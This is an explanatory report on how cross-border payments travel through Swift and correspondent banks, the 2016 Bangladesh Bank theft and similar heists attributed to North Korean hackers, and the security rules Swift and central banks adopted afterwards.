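# International coordination against AI-enabled attacks on cross-border payment systems

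## What is a payment messaging network, and who watches over it?

A payment messaging network carries payment orders between banks but does not move the money itself. The largest one for cross-border payments is Swift, a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks (older texts write SWIFT, for Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication). Banks pay out very large sums on the basis of Swift messages, which gives thieves a reason to forge them. Over the past decade thieves, some of them linked to North Korea, have robbed banks by sending false orders. In 2026 financial regulators began to warn that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, could make such attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous.

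In an attack on a cross-border payment system, the bank that loses the money, the bank that pays it out and the bank where the thieves collect it usually answer to different governments, and the network answers to yet another. Whether those governments and their central banks could respond together depends largely on how a payment travels and who has authority over each step.

The network has over 11,500 users, both financial institutions and other companies, in more than 200 countries and territories, according to Swift's *Global Currency Tracker* (2026). FIN, the Swift service for individual structured messages, carried an average of 44.8 million messages a day in 2022, up 6.6% on the year before (Swift, *Monthly FIN traffic evolution*). Payments make up only part of that traffic. On 30 November 2021, then the busiest day on record, 25.9 million of the 50.3 million messages concerned securities.

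### One payment from Dhaka to Manila

Suppose a clothing company in Dhaka owes a supplier in Manila $50,000. The company tells its bank to pay, and the bank takes the money from the company's account. But the Dhaka bank cannot put dollars directly into the supplier's account in Manila. It keeps its dollars at a correspondent bank in New York. A correspondent bank holds an account for a foreign bank and makes payments on its instructions. The supplier's bank in Manila also has a correspondent in New York.

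The Dhaka bank now sends its correspondent a Swift message with an instruction to debit the Dhaka bank's account by $50,000 and pass the money on for the supplier. The correspondent makes the debit. If the Manila bank has its account at the same New York bank, that bank simply credits it. If not, the two New York banks settle with each other through Fedwire or CHIPS, and the second one credits the Manila bank. Fedwire is the Federal Reserve's system, which moves balances that banks hold at the central bank one payment at a time. CHIPS is a private system that offsets banks' payments against each other. In both cases, the Manila bank then credits the supplier.

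Swift carried the messages in this chain. The money moved as entries on accounts, and between the two New York banks through a settlement system that Swift does not run. Payments in euros follow the same pattern with a different settlement system, T2, which replaced TARGET2 on 20 March 2023 (National Bank of Belgium, *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services*, 2024). The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), in which central banks set standards for payment systems, says that most cross-border payments travel through correspondent banks. It adds that this network is reportedly shrinking and becoming more concentrated, so more of the traffic depends on fewer banks.

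The order can travel by the serial method or the cover method. In the serial method it passes from bank to bank along the chain, as above. In the cover method the Dhaka bank sends the customer's order straight to Manila and sends a separate message to New York to move the dollars. The Global Treasurer's *SWIFT Message MT202 COV* (2009) describes a customer in Brussels paying a London invoice of $10,500 this way. The Brussels bank sends one message to London and another to its correspondent in New York, which pays the London bank's account at a second New York bank. The Payments Market Practice Group (PMPG), in which bank specialists agree on how to use these messages, says most commercial payments go serially. Both methods remain in use because of time zones and the limits of clearing systems, according to PMPG's *MT202 COV Market Practice Guidelines*.

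The route affects what the bank in the middle can see. According to FStech's *Nowhere to Hide*, until November 2009 the message that moved the dollars in the cover method contained no information about the payer or payee, so a New York bank could move money without knowing whose it was. The later format includes those details. In the newest message standard, ISO 20022, the customer's order and the cover message also share a reference number that links them, according to Citi's *ISO 20022*. A New York bank can therefore check the names on the Dhaka company's payment, but it cannot see whether the company ordered it.

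### Why a false order looks genuine

In most banks, one employee enters a payment message and another approves it. The bank's Swift software then signs the message with a cryptographic key, a secret number that only this bank should hold. The network checks the signature and the format. The National Bank of Belgium's *Lijst van veilige zakelijke betalingsprocedures en -protocollen* (a list of secure payment protocols) includes message validation among the features of Swift's FIN service. The receiving bank accepts payment messages only from banks it has authorised.

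All of this establishes that the message left the Dhaka bank's system and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that anyone at the bank meant to send it. An intruder who has taken over the right computers and passwords sends orders through the same software with the same key, so the messages are valid. The New York correspondent can only look for something odd in the content, such as a new payee, a strange amount or an unusual hour, and many legitimate payments look odd too.

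In security terms, a bank's endpoint is its own computers, staff and procedures for sending and receiving payment messages. The core is the network of central systems that Swift runs between the endpoints. The 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank was an endpoint attack. An attack on the core would mean altering messages in transit, forging the keys of many banks at once or shutting the service down. It would be far more damaging, and presumably far harder, since one specialised organisation defends the core while thousands of banks with very uneven resources defend the endpoints.

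Central banks warned in the CPMI's *Reducing the risk of wholesale payments fraud related to endpoint security* (2018) that fraud through one weak endpoint may still harm a whole payment system and the broader economy. The harm probably spreads through doubt about which messages are genuine. If a correspondent learns that false orders are coming from one bank, it can stop honouring that bank's messages and keep processing the rest. But if it suspects fifty banks, it has to choose between paying thieves and delaying many real payments.

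### To steal, to stop, to corrupt

Thieves need the network to work so that their order passes every check and the money arrives. They also need time for the cash-out, when they turn the stolen money into cash, casino chips or cryptocurrency that is hard to trace or freeze. The victim may notice nothing until someone compares the bank's records with the correspondent's statement.

An attacker who wants to stop payments has the opposite interest. Locking the Dhaka bank's computers would stop payments for that bank's customers, but locking those of a New York correspondent bank, Fedwire or Swift's core would stop payments for customers of banks in many countries, and the harm would grow by the hour. The attack would be obvious immediately, and there would be no stolen money to trace.

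Corrupting records is the least familiar of the three aims and might be the hardest to repair. If an intruder changes balances so that the Dhaka bank and its correspondent disagree about how many dollars remain in the account, neither can safely pay until they work out which figure is right. If the changes began weeks earlier, the backups may be wrong too. A thief may also combine aims by tampering with records to hide a theft or causing an outage to distract the staff.

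### Finality

Settled payments are deliberately hard to undo. Once the Federal Reserve has credited a bank through Fedwire, the payment is final, and the receiving bank can use the money without fear of a reversal. In the European Union, the Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 keeps transfer orders irrevocable once they have entered a designated system, even if the sending bank becomes insolvent, as the European Commission explains in its proposal to turn the directive into a regulation. Without such a rule, a bank's failure would cast doubt on every payment it had recently made and on any payments the recipients had since made with that money.

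Finality means that nobody will simply reverse the payment, so the victim has to claim the money from whoever now holds it. It does not make a thief the lawful owner. A recall is another message, in which the Dhaka bank asks the banks down the chain to stop the payment or send it back. It works only if the money is still there and the bank that holds it agrees.

There is little time for this. Swift reports that 75% of payments on its network reach the beneficiary's bank within 10 minutes. Crediting the supplier's account may take longer because the bank in Manila still has to process the payment, and that delay is often the victim's best chance. Instant payments remove most of that chance, since they reach the payee within seconds and are normally final. Swift and more than 30 banks are developing a scheme for retail payments that would settle instantly wherever domestic systems and rules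 allow.

### Who can give orders

National supervisors oversee banks. In Bangladesh and the Philippines the supervisor is the central bank, while in New York the Federal Reserve shares the role with other federal and state agencies. A supervisor can inspect a bank, require it to fix its security and penalise it if it refuses, but its authority is broadly limited to banks and branches in its own territory. Bangladesh's authorities are therefore responsible for supervising the Dhaka bank's endpoint, even when the bank's dollar payments pass through New York.

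The European Union has gone further than most in writing such duties into law shared by its member states. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and many other financial firms since 17 January 2025, with binding rules on security, testing and incident reports. These rules take time to make endpoints secure, though. *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report* (Goret and de Guzman, 2025) describes a July 2024 survey of 132 firms, many of which did not expect full, working compliance by the January 2025 date. The main gaps included identity management and monitoring, the controls that matter most against an intruder who uses a bank's own credentials.

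Swift is neither a bank nor a payment system, and for most of its history no supervisor could give it a formal order about its security. The central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, set up a joint arrangement to oversee it in the late 1990s because so many payment systems had come to depend on it. The National Bank of Belgium leads the arrangement because Swift has its seat in Belgium. *Remarks by the ECB on the oversight of SWIFT*, published by Central Banking, lists the focus of this oversight as technical security, reliability, resilience and governance. *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)*, a Financial Forum article by the Belgian central bank's head of Swift oversight, describes how the work is divided. A technical group does the fieldwork, an Oversight Group decides strategy, an executive group takes the conclusions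 to Swift's board, and a wider Oversight Forum brings in central banks from the G20, a larger group of major economies.

The Oversight Group includes the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan. Bangladesh and the Philippines, where the example payment begins and ends, are not represented in it.

Until recently this group relied on what central bankers call moral suasion. It set out expectations, and Swift met them because ignoring them would have been unwise. A Belgian law that took effect on 1 January 2026 also imposes legal duties. Its provisions appear in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2025), the committee text of the bill on overseeing providers of financial messaging services. The strictest duties fall on any provider in Belgium that handles at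 least a billion financial messages a year. At its 2022 pace, Swift would pass that threshold in about 22 days.

Such a provider must report major incidents to the National Bank of Belgium on the day they happen and, at least once every three years, let testers imitate real attackers against its live systems. The Bank can set a deadline for repairs. If the provider misses it, the Bank can replace the managers or suspend the service. In extreme urgency, it can do so without first setting a deadline. Fines can reach 10% of annual net turnover.

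These duties begin only once the Bank has formally designated a provider. A designation takes effect at least six months after notice, so the duties could not have bound Swift before July 2026. Vincent Versluys, who wrote the section on Swift in Goret and de Guzman's article, expected the designation during 2026. Swift has meanwhile rebuilt its governance to fit the new legal framework, announcing a 15-member Supervisory Board in October (Swift, 2026).

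The law's same-day reporting requirement would probably not apply to an attack like the one on Bangladesh's central bank. The law defines a major incident by the harm to the provider's own functioning, and a false order sent from a customer's hijacked computers leaves Swift's systems running normally. The law does cover customers' computers indirectly, since Swift must continuously check that its customers meet its published conditions of access and must have procedures for suspending those that fail.

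The second limit is that the National Bank of Belgium's cooperation agreements with other central banks are explicitly non-binding. The Bank has to consult them before it issues general rules and may share confidential information with them, but it keeps the power to give orders. In a crisis, the Federal Reserve could give orders to the correspondent bank in New York, but it would have to persuade the National Bank of Belgium to act on Swift.

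The remaining bodies can only make recommendations. The CPMI meets in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, and its standards take effect when its members apply them at home. The title of the CPMI's *Central banks urge industry wide take-up of strategy* (2018) reflects this limit. A year later, in its toolkit for carrying out that strategy, the CPMI stated that the work depended on operators and participants taking it up.

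Finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, mainly from the G20, coordinate their policies through the Financial Stability Board (FSB). G20 leaders set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis, to watch for risks that cross borders and to press members to apply agreed standards. The standards it promotes include the CPMI's strategy (FSB, 2018). The FSB can publish a member's failings, which carries some weight among finance ministries, but it cannot force members to comply.

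The G7 Cyber Expert Group is smaller and narrower. Since 2015 it has coordinated cyber policy for the financial sector among the G7's finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, and it runs joint exercises. Its guidance is not binding either, but its members include the authorities over the dollar, the euro, the yen and sterling, each able to give orders at home. Belgium is not a G7 country, so the one authority with legal power over Swift's core is not a national member of the group.

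## How did thieves rob banks through Swift?

On the evening of Thursday 4 February 2016, thieves sent false payment orders from the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Bangladesh Bank keeps about $1 billion of its reserves there, so the New York Fed serves it as a correspondent bank serves a commercial bank. The orders totaled about $951 million, and the New York Fed paid out $101 million. A bank in Sri Lanka sent back $20 million of that. The other $81 million reached four accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), a large bank in Manila, and most of it then disappeared through casinos.

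The sums are well established. The U.S. Department of Justice gives all of them in *United States of America v. Jon Chang Hyok* (2020), its indictment of three men accused of hacking for North Korean military intelligence. An unpublished Bangladeshi government inquiry, described in The Daily Star's *The billion-dollar hit job*, counted 35 orders worth $951.01 million. In *United States of America v. Park Jin Hyok*, FBI agent Shields (2018) swore to the same payments but gave the attempted total only as close to $1 billion.

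Shields is the best source on the break-in. The most detailed source on Manila is the complaint Bangladesh Bank (2019) filed against RCBC in New York. It is one side's case, though Bangladesh Bank drew on RCBC's internal records and on testimony to the Philippine Senate.

### A year inside the bank

The group began researching banks in Bangladesh in October 2014, according to Shields. On 29 January 2015 one of its email accounts sent ten messages to sixteen addresses at Bangladesh Bank. The sender claimed to want a job and included a link to a résumé. Two more messages followed in February, and by the 24th at least three of the bank's computers had tried to download the file. In March the intruders installed a backdoor, a program that lets an attacker return to a computer at will. They disguised its traffic as ordinary encrypted traffic, which security software often leaves alone.

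The group's partners in Manila were already preparing to receive the money. On 15 May 2015 they opened five dollar accounts at RCBC's Jupiter Street branch, each with $500 and in the name of a person who did not exist. All five customers claimed the same salary, 1.5 million pesos a month. RCBC's welcome letters to four of them came back undeliverable, and Bangladesh Bank alleges that the branch concealed this. The accounts then went unused for almost nine months.

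Bangladesh Bank's network was easy to move around in. A police forensics chief in Dhaka told Reuters reporters Das and Spicer, who reconstructed the theft in July 2016, that the bank had no firewall and had connected its Swift computers with second-hand $10 switches. During 2015 the bank had also linked a new domestic payment system to its Swift system. The government inquiry concluded that this link made the Swift system reachable from any computer on the local network. Swift disagreed, and one of its managers wrote to the bank's governor that the logs showed a compromised user account and that the new link was not involved.

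The intruders reached the Swift system on 29 January 2016, a year to the day after the first job application. They had a Swift operator's credentials and had been logging in for short test runs since 24 January. Shields records at least four attempts to log in to the machine itself. One used the name of a South American currency exchange that the same group was attacking, presumably because somebody had mixed up the two attacks.

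It is still unclear whether anyone inside the bank helped the thieves. The inquiry had "serious suspicion" of at least two officials but no conclusive evidence, and a Swift executive also raised the possibility of inside help. Senior police in Dhaka told Das and Spicer that they were questioning officials only for negligence. The thieves could have got in through the job-application emails without an insider.

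### Thirty-five orders

The thieves logged in at about 8:36 pm on Thursday, after the bank had closed for Bangladesh's Friday and Saturday weekend. Between 8:55 and 10:30 pm, when it was still morning in New York, they sent 36 orders.

RCBC has no account at the New York Fed, so the money had to go through a commercial bank where RCBC had one. Thirty-five of the 36 orders did not name such a bank, and the New York Fed rejected them. The thieves added the names and sent 34 of the orders again by about 1 am.

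Published counts differ because the thieves sent 70 messages, but only 35 orders were ever complete. The complete orders were the 34 corrected ones and a $20 million payment to Sri Lanka that had been complete from the start. The figure of 70 appears in Schofield (2020), a New York judge's ruling in *Bangladesh Bank v. Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation* that takes Bangladesh Bank's facts as true only for the purpose of a motion. Das and Spicer count 35 orders in each batch, which also makes 70.

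Four corrected orders totaling $81,001,662.12 went through between 12:26 and 1:02 pm New York time. Reuters (2016) reported that the New York Fed had blocked the same four requests hours earlier because they lacked routing information. The stated purposes, a mass transit project in Dhaka, a power station, bridges and a consultant's fee, looked plausible for a government's account, but all four payees were private individuals. Bangladesh Bank had sent the New York Fed 285 orders in the eight months to January 2016, and a source close to the bank told Das and Spicer that none of them had paid an individual.

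Nobody at the New York Fed had to approve the four payments, because an order with the right format and Swift's authentication normally went through automatically. About ten people handled the exceptions, and they usually looked for unusual patterns the day after payment. The New York Fed's general counsel, Thomas Baxter, later told a member of Congress that its procedures "are not designed to protect our customers from an unauthorized transfer" (quoted in *Bangladesh reserve heist*). *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New York Fed feared such cyber attacks* (Spicer and Finkle, 2016) reports that senior security officials there had considered whether criminals might take over a foreign central bank's computers and had judged it unlikely.

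The thieves had already taken steps to hide the theft from staff in Dhaka. Bangladesh Bank's system normally printed each Swift message, and staff checked the printouts. The thieves' software deleted the records of the false orders and stopped the printer. The thieves logged out at 3:59 am on Friday. They had set part of the software to delete itself on Saturday morning, but staff shut down the server on Friday, so the deletion never ran and investigators got a copy of the software.

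### The clock

Bangladesh Bank closed on Friday and Saturday, the New York Fed on Saturday and Sunday, and RCBC from Saturday through Monday 8 February, the Chinese New Year holiday. From the thieves' first order until Tuesday morning, the three banks were never all open on the same day. The times below come from Bangladesh Bank's complaint and from Das and Spicer, and are converted to each city's local time.

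| Event | Dhaka | New York | Manila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves send the first orders | Thu 8:55 pm | Thu 9:55 am | Thu 10:55 pm |
| New York Fed pays the four Manila orders | Thu 11:26 pm to Fri 12:02 am | Thu 12:26 to 1:02 pm | Fri 1:26 to 2:02 am |
| New York Fed sends its first query to Dhaka | Fri, about 4 am | Thu, about 5 pm | Fri, about 6 am |
| Duty officer in Dhaka finds no printed messages | Fri 10:30 am | Thu 11:30 pm | Fri 12:30 pm |
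| First large transfer out of the false accounts | Fri 1:13 pm | Fri 2:13 am | Fri 3:13 pm |
| RCBC lifts a 45-minute hold on the accounts | Fri 5:30 pm | Fri 6:30 am | Fri 7:30 pm |
| Dhaka staff print the messages and see the theft | Sat 12:30 pm | Sat 1:30 am | Sat 2:30 pm |
| Somebody logs RCBC off Swift | Sun 4:54 am | Sat 5:54 pm | Sun 6:54 am |
| Dhaka gets a Swift warning out to New York | Mon, about noon | Mon, about 1 am | Mon, about 2 pm |
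| Dhaka asks RCBC to freeze the accounts | Mon 5:05 pm | Mon 6:05 am | Mon 7:05 pm |
| RCBC logs on and receives the request | Tue 7:11 am | Mon 8:11 pm | Tue 9:11 am |
| False accounts almost empty | Tue 9:37 am | Mon 10:37 pm | Tue 11:37 am |
| RCBC freezes them | Tue 1:31 pm | Tue 2:31 am | Tue 3:31 pm |

The New York Fed had the earliest chance to stop the payments. By 11:30 am on Thursday it had received 35 defective orders from a customer that usually sent fewer than two a day, and it did not make the first of the four payments until almost an hour later. The last payment left at 1:02 pm, and roughly four hours later the Fed sent Dhaka its first query, about 12 of the requests. The times in the table do not quite support the government inquiry, which blamed the Fed for paying when it was already suspicious.

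The New York Fed's next steps are harder to excuse. On Friday its staff reviewed all the orders and sent two more queries, one of them about the four payments that had already gone to Manila. They sent these only through Swift, and the thieves had cut Dhaka off from its Swift messages. A former employee told Das and Spicer that customers often took up to three days to answer, so the silence alarmed nobody. Yet most of the money was still at RCBC that Friday. A request to freeze the accounts, sent before New York closed for the weekend, would have reached RCBC's Swift system about a day before somebody logged the system off, and more than three days before the largest withdrawals.

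Bangladesh Bank lost its first day to respond to the theft because of a printer failure. The duty officer arrived at 10:30 am on Friday, found no printed messages and could not print them manually. The officer assumed it was an ordinary fault and left 45 minutes later. Colleagues went home at about 12:30 pm, leaving the repair for later. On Saturday the Swift software would not start. Staff managed to print the messages at about 12:30 pm, 26 hours after the officer first looked for them.

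From then on Bangladesh Bank knew of the theft but could not reach the New York Fed. Its Swift connection was still down and it had no emergency contact in New York. Staff emailed an address on the New York Fed's website three times. In the first email, they said somebody had hacked their system and asked the Fed to stop all payments. New York Fed staff read that address only on weekdays, and the phone and fax numbers on the site were also for weekdays only. Bangladesh Bank also contacted Swift that Saturday, according to Gulf Times' *Fed had major lapse in robbery*. The bank's governor heard of the theft on Sunday.

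Bangladesh Bank did not send a Swift message to New York until about noon on Monday. Staff there came in at 7:30 am local time, 54 hours after Dhaka had discovered the theft. The request to RCBC went out at 5:05 pm, five hours after the warning to New York, and then waited 14 hours because RCBC was off the network. Bangladesh Bank alleges that somebody at RCBC's head office logged the bank off on purpose, but the motive is inferred from the timing.

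The long weekend had delayed the movement of the money as well as the warnings. When Dhaka discovered the theft, about $58 million was still in the four false accounts, and it stayed there for another 68 hours because the branch was closed. Most of the loss depended on what happened in two short periods: the 45 minutes on Friday evening when RCBC had a hold on the accounts, and the 2 hours and 26 minutes on Tuesday morning between RCBC's receipt of the request and the last big transfer.

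### Manila

Before noon on Friday, a casino operator phoned the manager of the Jupiter Street branch to ask whether a large deposit had arrived. At about 3 pm the branch opened another account, in a businessman's name, with a driving licence dated that day. Thirteen minutes later $22.7 million moved into it from one of the false accounts. The branch recorded this as a cash withdrawal, although it did not have that much cash. Part of the money went on to Philrem, a remittance company, which exchanged it for pesos.

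At 5:49 pm an operations manager in RCBC's settlements department reported the sudden deposits in accounts that had never been used. The report passed up through several managers, and by about 7 pm the bank had put a hold on the accounts. Another executive then consulted the branch manager, who described the customers as wealthy casino clients and the payments as expected. The executive had the hold lifted at about 7:30 pm. Meanwhile the branch had sent for 20 million pesos in cash, put the notes in a cardboard box and handed them over in the car park. The branch's cameras were out of order from 4 to 9 February, and a later investigation found that someone had tampered with them.

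Little had left RCBC by then. The cash and the cheques drawn that afternoon came to 655 million pesos, nearly $14 million at the day's exchange rate. On Tuesday the branch moved $15.2 million out of the false accounts at 10:24 am, more than an hour after Bangladesh Bank's request arrived. RCBC's settlements staff say they began forwarding the request to the branch at 10:59 am. Another $42.9 million left the accounts between 11:19 and 11:37 am. The hold at 3:31 pm froze $68,335.63.

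RCBC told Bangladesh Bank that it had frozen the remaining proceeds. It did not mention that almost nothing remained in those accounts, or that much of the money was in other accounts at RCBC. On Wednesday its treasury exchanged another $15 million into pesos for Philrem. The last transfers into Philrem's accounts came on Thursday 11 February, and RCBC filed its reports of suspicious transactions on Friday morning. When the Philippine Senate asked about this, RCBC's officers cited bank secrecy. Reuters' *Bangladesh sues RCBC over cyberheist at New York Fed* (2019) reported that a Philippine court later convicted the branch manager of money laundering.

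The thieves needed casinos because Philippine law against money laundering did not then cover them, though the country's Congress has since extended it to them. Philrem paid 1.365 billion pesos, about $29 million, into the account of the company that runs the Solaire casino. Solaire exchanged the money for chips for a group of gamblers, some of whom played through junkets, businesses that run private rooms for high-spending players. About $21 million more went to a company that operated the Midas casino. Philrem's owners said they had delivered the remaining $31 million or so in cash, mostly to one gambler, but the witnesses contradicted one another about who had handed what to whom.

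There was still time to recover some of the money, at least at Solaire, where the gamblers kept playing until 10 March. The casino then ended their sessions and seized their remaining chips, worth about 107 million pesos ($2.3 million). Bangladesh Bank's governor had already spoken to his Philippine counterpart on 11 February. He told the government inquiry that the Philippine side had urged secrecy so that the culprits would not escape and the money might be returned quickly. Bangladesh Bank did not inform any intelligence agency until 1 March, a day after a Manila newspaper broke the story.

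### What saved the other $870 million

The thieves got away with about 8.5% of what they had ordered. The New York Fed never paid 30 of the 35 orders, worth some $850 million, as Dark Reading's *Bangladesh Bank Theft* and other reports of Baxter's letter confirm. Sources told Das and Spicer that a coincidence had helped, and one person familiar with the matter called the outcome a "total fluke". RCBC's branch was in Jupiter Street, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran, so staff checking for sanctions breaches noticed the name.

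That story may be a little too neat. The four orders that New York paid also had Jupiter in them. Staff had already set other orders aside for a sanctions review on Thursday, but Das and Spicer's sources say the name raised alarm on Friday. The coincidence probably turned a routine review into a thorough one. Either way, the New York Fed caught most of the theft through a check it ran for another purpose, after the first payments had gone out.

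The $20 million sent to Sri Lanka came back because staff at Pan Asia Banking Corporation read the order. They noticed that the payee's name, "Shalika Fundation", was misspelled, and they also thought the amount unusual. Early coverage such as Reuters' *How a Typo Helped Stop a $1 Billion Bank Heist* (2016) gave the misspelling most of the credit, but the size of the payment might have been enough for the bank to hold it anyway.

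The thieves had waited a year, but they were careless on the night. They left out routing information that any correspondent bank requires, lost an order while correcting the rest, and misspelled a payee's name. If the first batch had been complete, more of it might have gone through before anyone in New York looked. Relying on alert staff has limits. An employee in RCBC's settlements department saw the problem on the first day and the bank acted on the warning, but someone more senior reversed the decision.

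### Other banks

US prosecutors attribute five more thefts of this kind to the same North Korean group. The sums in the table come from the indictment, and the information on returned money comes from Shields. The indictment does not cover what the banks later got back, so a gap in the last column does not mean a total loss.

| Bank | Date | Sent to the thieves' accounts | Further sums tried | Known to have come back |
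|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank in Hanoi | 9 Dec 2015 | €2 million, to Slovenia and Bulgaria | $3.4 million, A$1 million and ¥90 million | Not stated |
| Bangladesh Bank | 4 Feb 2016 | $101 million, to the Philippines and Sri Lanka | About $850 million | $20 million from Sri Lanka; by 2018, less than half of the $81 million |
| An African bank | 20 Jul 2016 | $104.1 million, to Taiwan, Thailand and Cambodia | None listed | All of it |
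| Far Eastern International Bank, Taiwan | 3 Oct 2017 | $60.1 million, to Sri Lanka, Cambodia and the US | None listed | Not stated |
| Bancomext, Mexico | 9 Jan 2018 | $110 million, to South Korea | None listed | Not stated |
| A bank in Malta | 12 Feb 2019 | $6.4 million and €7.1 million, to Hong Kong, the UK, the US and the Czech Republic | None listed | Not stated |

The banks sent roughly $390 million in total, and at least $124 million of it came back. The Hanoi and Maltese entries fit attacks that Tien Phong Bank and Bank of Valletta have disclosed. The indictment covers only one group of suspects and does not include Banco del Austro in Ecuador, Cosmos Bank in India or Banco de Chile, which also lost money to false Swift orders between 2015 and 2018.

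All six were endpoint attacks, and the hackers hid each theft in a way that suited the bank. The Hanoi bank, for example, connected to Swift through an outside company and read its records only as electronic documents. The hackers' software removed the false orders from those documents as employees opened them. In Mexico, after the money had gone to South Korea, the hackers released malicious software on more than 400 of Bancomext's computers.

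This kind of work takes time, which gives the bank its best chance to find the intruders. The same group was inside the network of a bank in the Philippines from November 2015, using some of the tools it used in Dhaka. That bank found the intruders before they sent any transfers.

Weekends matter less than the Bangladesh case suggests. Of the six dates in the indictment, only 4 February 2016 comes just before a weekend. The other five are Tuesdays and Wednesdays, although the theft in Taiwan was on the eve of a public holiday. The hackers did pay attention to working hours. Shields found that, days before one theft in 2016, a member of the group had looked up the time zone of a correspondent bank they meant to use.

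Every theft needed someone to collect the money. In January 2019, weeks before the false orders went out in the Maltese theft, a hacker was discussing with a money launderer, Ghaleb Alaumary, accounts that could receive the money. The African bank's case shows how much depends on this stage. It sent out slightly more than the New York Fed had paid out from Bangladesh Bank's account, and the hackers had covered their tracks with similar software. But when the African bank asked for its money, the banks in Asia that had received it gave it back. According to Bangladesh Bank, RCBC had its request on Tuesday morning but kept moving the money until Thursday.

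## What did Swift and the central banks change afterwards, and did it help?

The six Swift thefts in the US indictment all began at the banks' endpoints, which Swift did not run and could not inspect. In an announcement carried by FF News as *Customer Security Programme Released by Swift*, Swift said nobody had compromised its network, software or core messaging services, and it promised to set a security baseline for its customers. The resulting Customer Security Programme (CSP) is now the nearest thing to a worldwide security rule for banks' endpoints. Central banks followed in 2018 with a strategy that covers other payment systems as well as Swift.

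### What a bank has to do

The rules are in the Customer Security Controls Framework. Deloitte's *Swift CSP compliance* lists 26 mandatory and 6 advisory controls in the 2026 version, which Swift applies to every user this year. Swift's *Understand Controls* groups them under three objectives. A bank must secure its environment, for example by keeping the machines that send payment messages apart from its office network and restricting their access to the internet. It must limit who can use those machines and protect the passwords. It must also watch for unusual activity and have a plan for incidents. Bangladesh Bank reportedly had no firewall in 2016, so it would have failed the first objective.

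Swift publishes each version of its Customer Security Controls Framework in July, a year before it takes effect, and banks have up to 18 months to prepare. New requirements start as advisory. This gives small banks time to find the money, but it makes the framework slow to change, which will matter more if AI speeds up attacks. The control on data passing between a bank's back office and its Swift system became mandatory only in the 2026 version, according to *Update to the SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework* by the German security consultancy usd. For now it covers only new connections. In *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026*, BDO expects the 2028 version to cover older ones too. Until then, a bank may be fully compliant while an old and poorly protected link feeds payment instructions into its Swift system.

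Every Swift user must file an attestation between July and December each year, stating how far it meets the mandatory controls. Swift's *Submit KYC-Security Attestation* says new users must do so before they go live. Since mid-2021 an independent assessor has had to check the attestation. The assessor can be an outside firm or the bank's own risk or audit staff, and the National Bank of Belgium reports that users split about evenly between the two. Swift began certifying assessors in 2023 because the quality of their work varied too much.

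Swift can also order an outside assessment at its own expense. The Payments Association's *Staying apace with Swift's Customer Security Programme* describes assessors arriving on site unannounced. Deloitte adds that Swift picks some of the assessed users at random.

Swift says a bank's counterparties can see its attestation once it is published, and that a bank can ask others for theirs. A correspondent bank in New York could therefore check the Dhaka bank's attestation before agreeing to hold its dollars, and could lower its limits or close the account if it found the attestation unsatisfactory. Swift credited this exchange with driving compliance early in the programme. The exchange gives banks a reason to improve their security, but also a reason to overstate it, especially where few correspondents are willing to serve them.

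Swift reserves the right to report users to their supervisors if they have no valid attestation, fail a mandatory control, skip the independent assessment, connect through a non-compliant provider or refuse an assessment that Swift has ordered. Supervisors can look up these lapses in a dedicated application and decide on any penalty, but many seem not to use it. The National Bank of Belgium wrote in 2024 that supervisors' use of the data had "fallen short of expectations". One reason was that some countries have several supervisors, which made it hard to establish who should have access.

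### How many banks comply

At the end of 2023, 86% of Swift's customers had a valid attestation and 84% reported meeting every mandatory control, according to the National Bank of Belgium. Swift's *Annual review 2024* reports that 94% of customers had valid attestations in 2024, covering more than 99% of traffic, and that 91% of those that attested had used an independent assessment. The two reports may count customers differently, so the apparent eight-point rise is uncertain.

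The missing 6% comes to roughly 700 of Swift's 11,500 connected institutions. They account for under 1% of traffic, so an outage among them would probably disrupt few payments, but traffic share is a poor measure of theft risk because a thief needs only one bank with a large balance abroad. Bangladesh Bank had such a balance in 2016, though it sent few payment orders to New York.

It is harder to know how reliable the other 94% of attestations are. If both of the Belgian figures refer to all customers, only about 2% of customers attested and admitted a gap. Yet Deloitte reports that 80% of large institutions failed their first assessment in 2025. Both can be true, since a bank can fail in September, fix the fault and attest honestly in December. Deloitte also sells these assessments, so it has an interest in making them sound difficult. Even so, such a high failure rate at large banks suggests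 that controls lapse between attestations, which an annual statement would not reveal.

Swift's own core gets a stricter check. Deloitte, an outside auditor, tested whether the controls behind Swift's messaging services worked throughout 2025 and gave an unqualified opinion, according to Swift's *ISAE 3000 Type 2 reports*. It was the fifteenth such review. No equivalent review covers the thousands of endpoints.

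### The central banks' strategy

The CPMI set up a task force on the problem in September 2016. Each bank had a strong reason to protect its own money, so the case for central banks to act rested on the harm to everyone else. If banks hold back payments because they doubt which messages are genuine, unsettled payments build up and banks run short of money they were counting on. The CPMI concluded that neither payment system operators nor individual banks could solve this alone.

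Its strategy of May 2018 has seven elements. The examples in the last column come from the practices that the CPMI collected in 2019.

| Element | What it asks of operators and banks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand the risks | Know their own weaknesses and the risk that users lose confidence in the whole system | A formal yearly assessment |
| 2. Set endpoint requirements | Have clear rules for preventing, detecting and responding to fraud | Rules on equipment, software, access and staff procedures |
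| 3. Promote adherence | Have ways of getting participants to follow the rules | Limits on access for a bank that does not fix its faults |
| 4. Provide information and tools | Help one another to prevent and detect fraud | Blocks on payments above a set amount or outside set hours |
| 5. Respond in time | Act quickly on a suspect payment, without undoing settled ones | Emergency hotlines that work day and night |
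| 6. Educate and share | Pass on what they learn about new threats | Warnings through existing industry groups |
| 7. Learn and coordinate | Update the rules and align them across systems | Regular contact with threat intelligence organisations |

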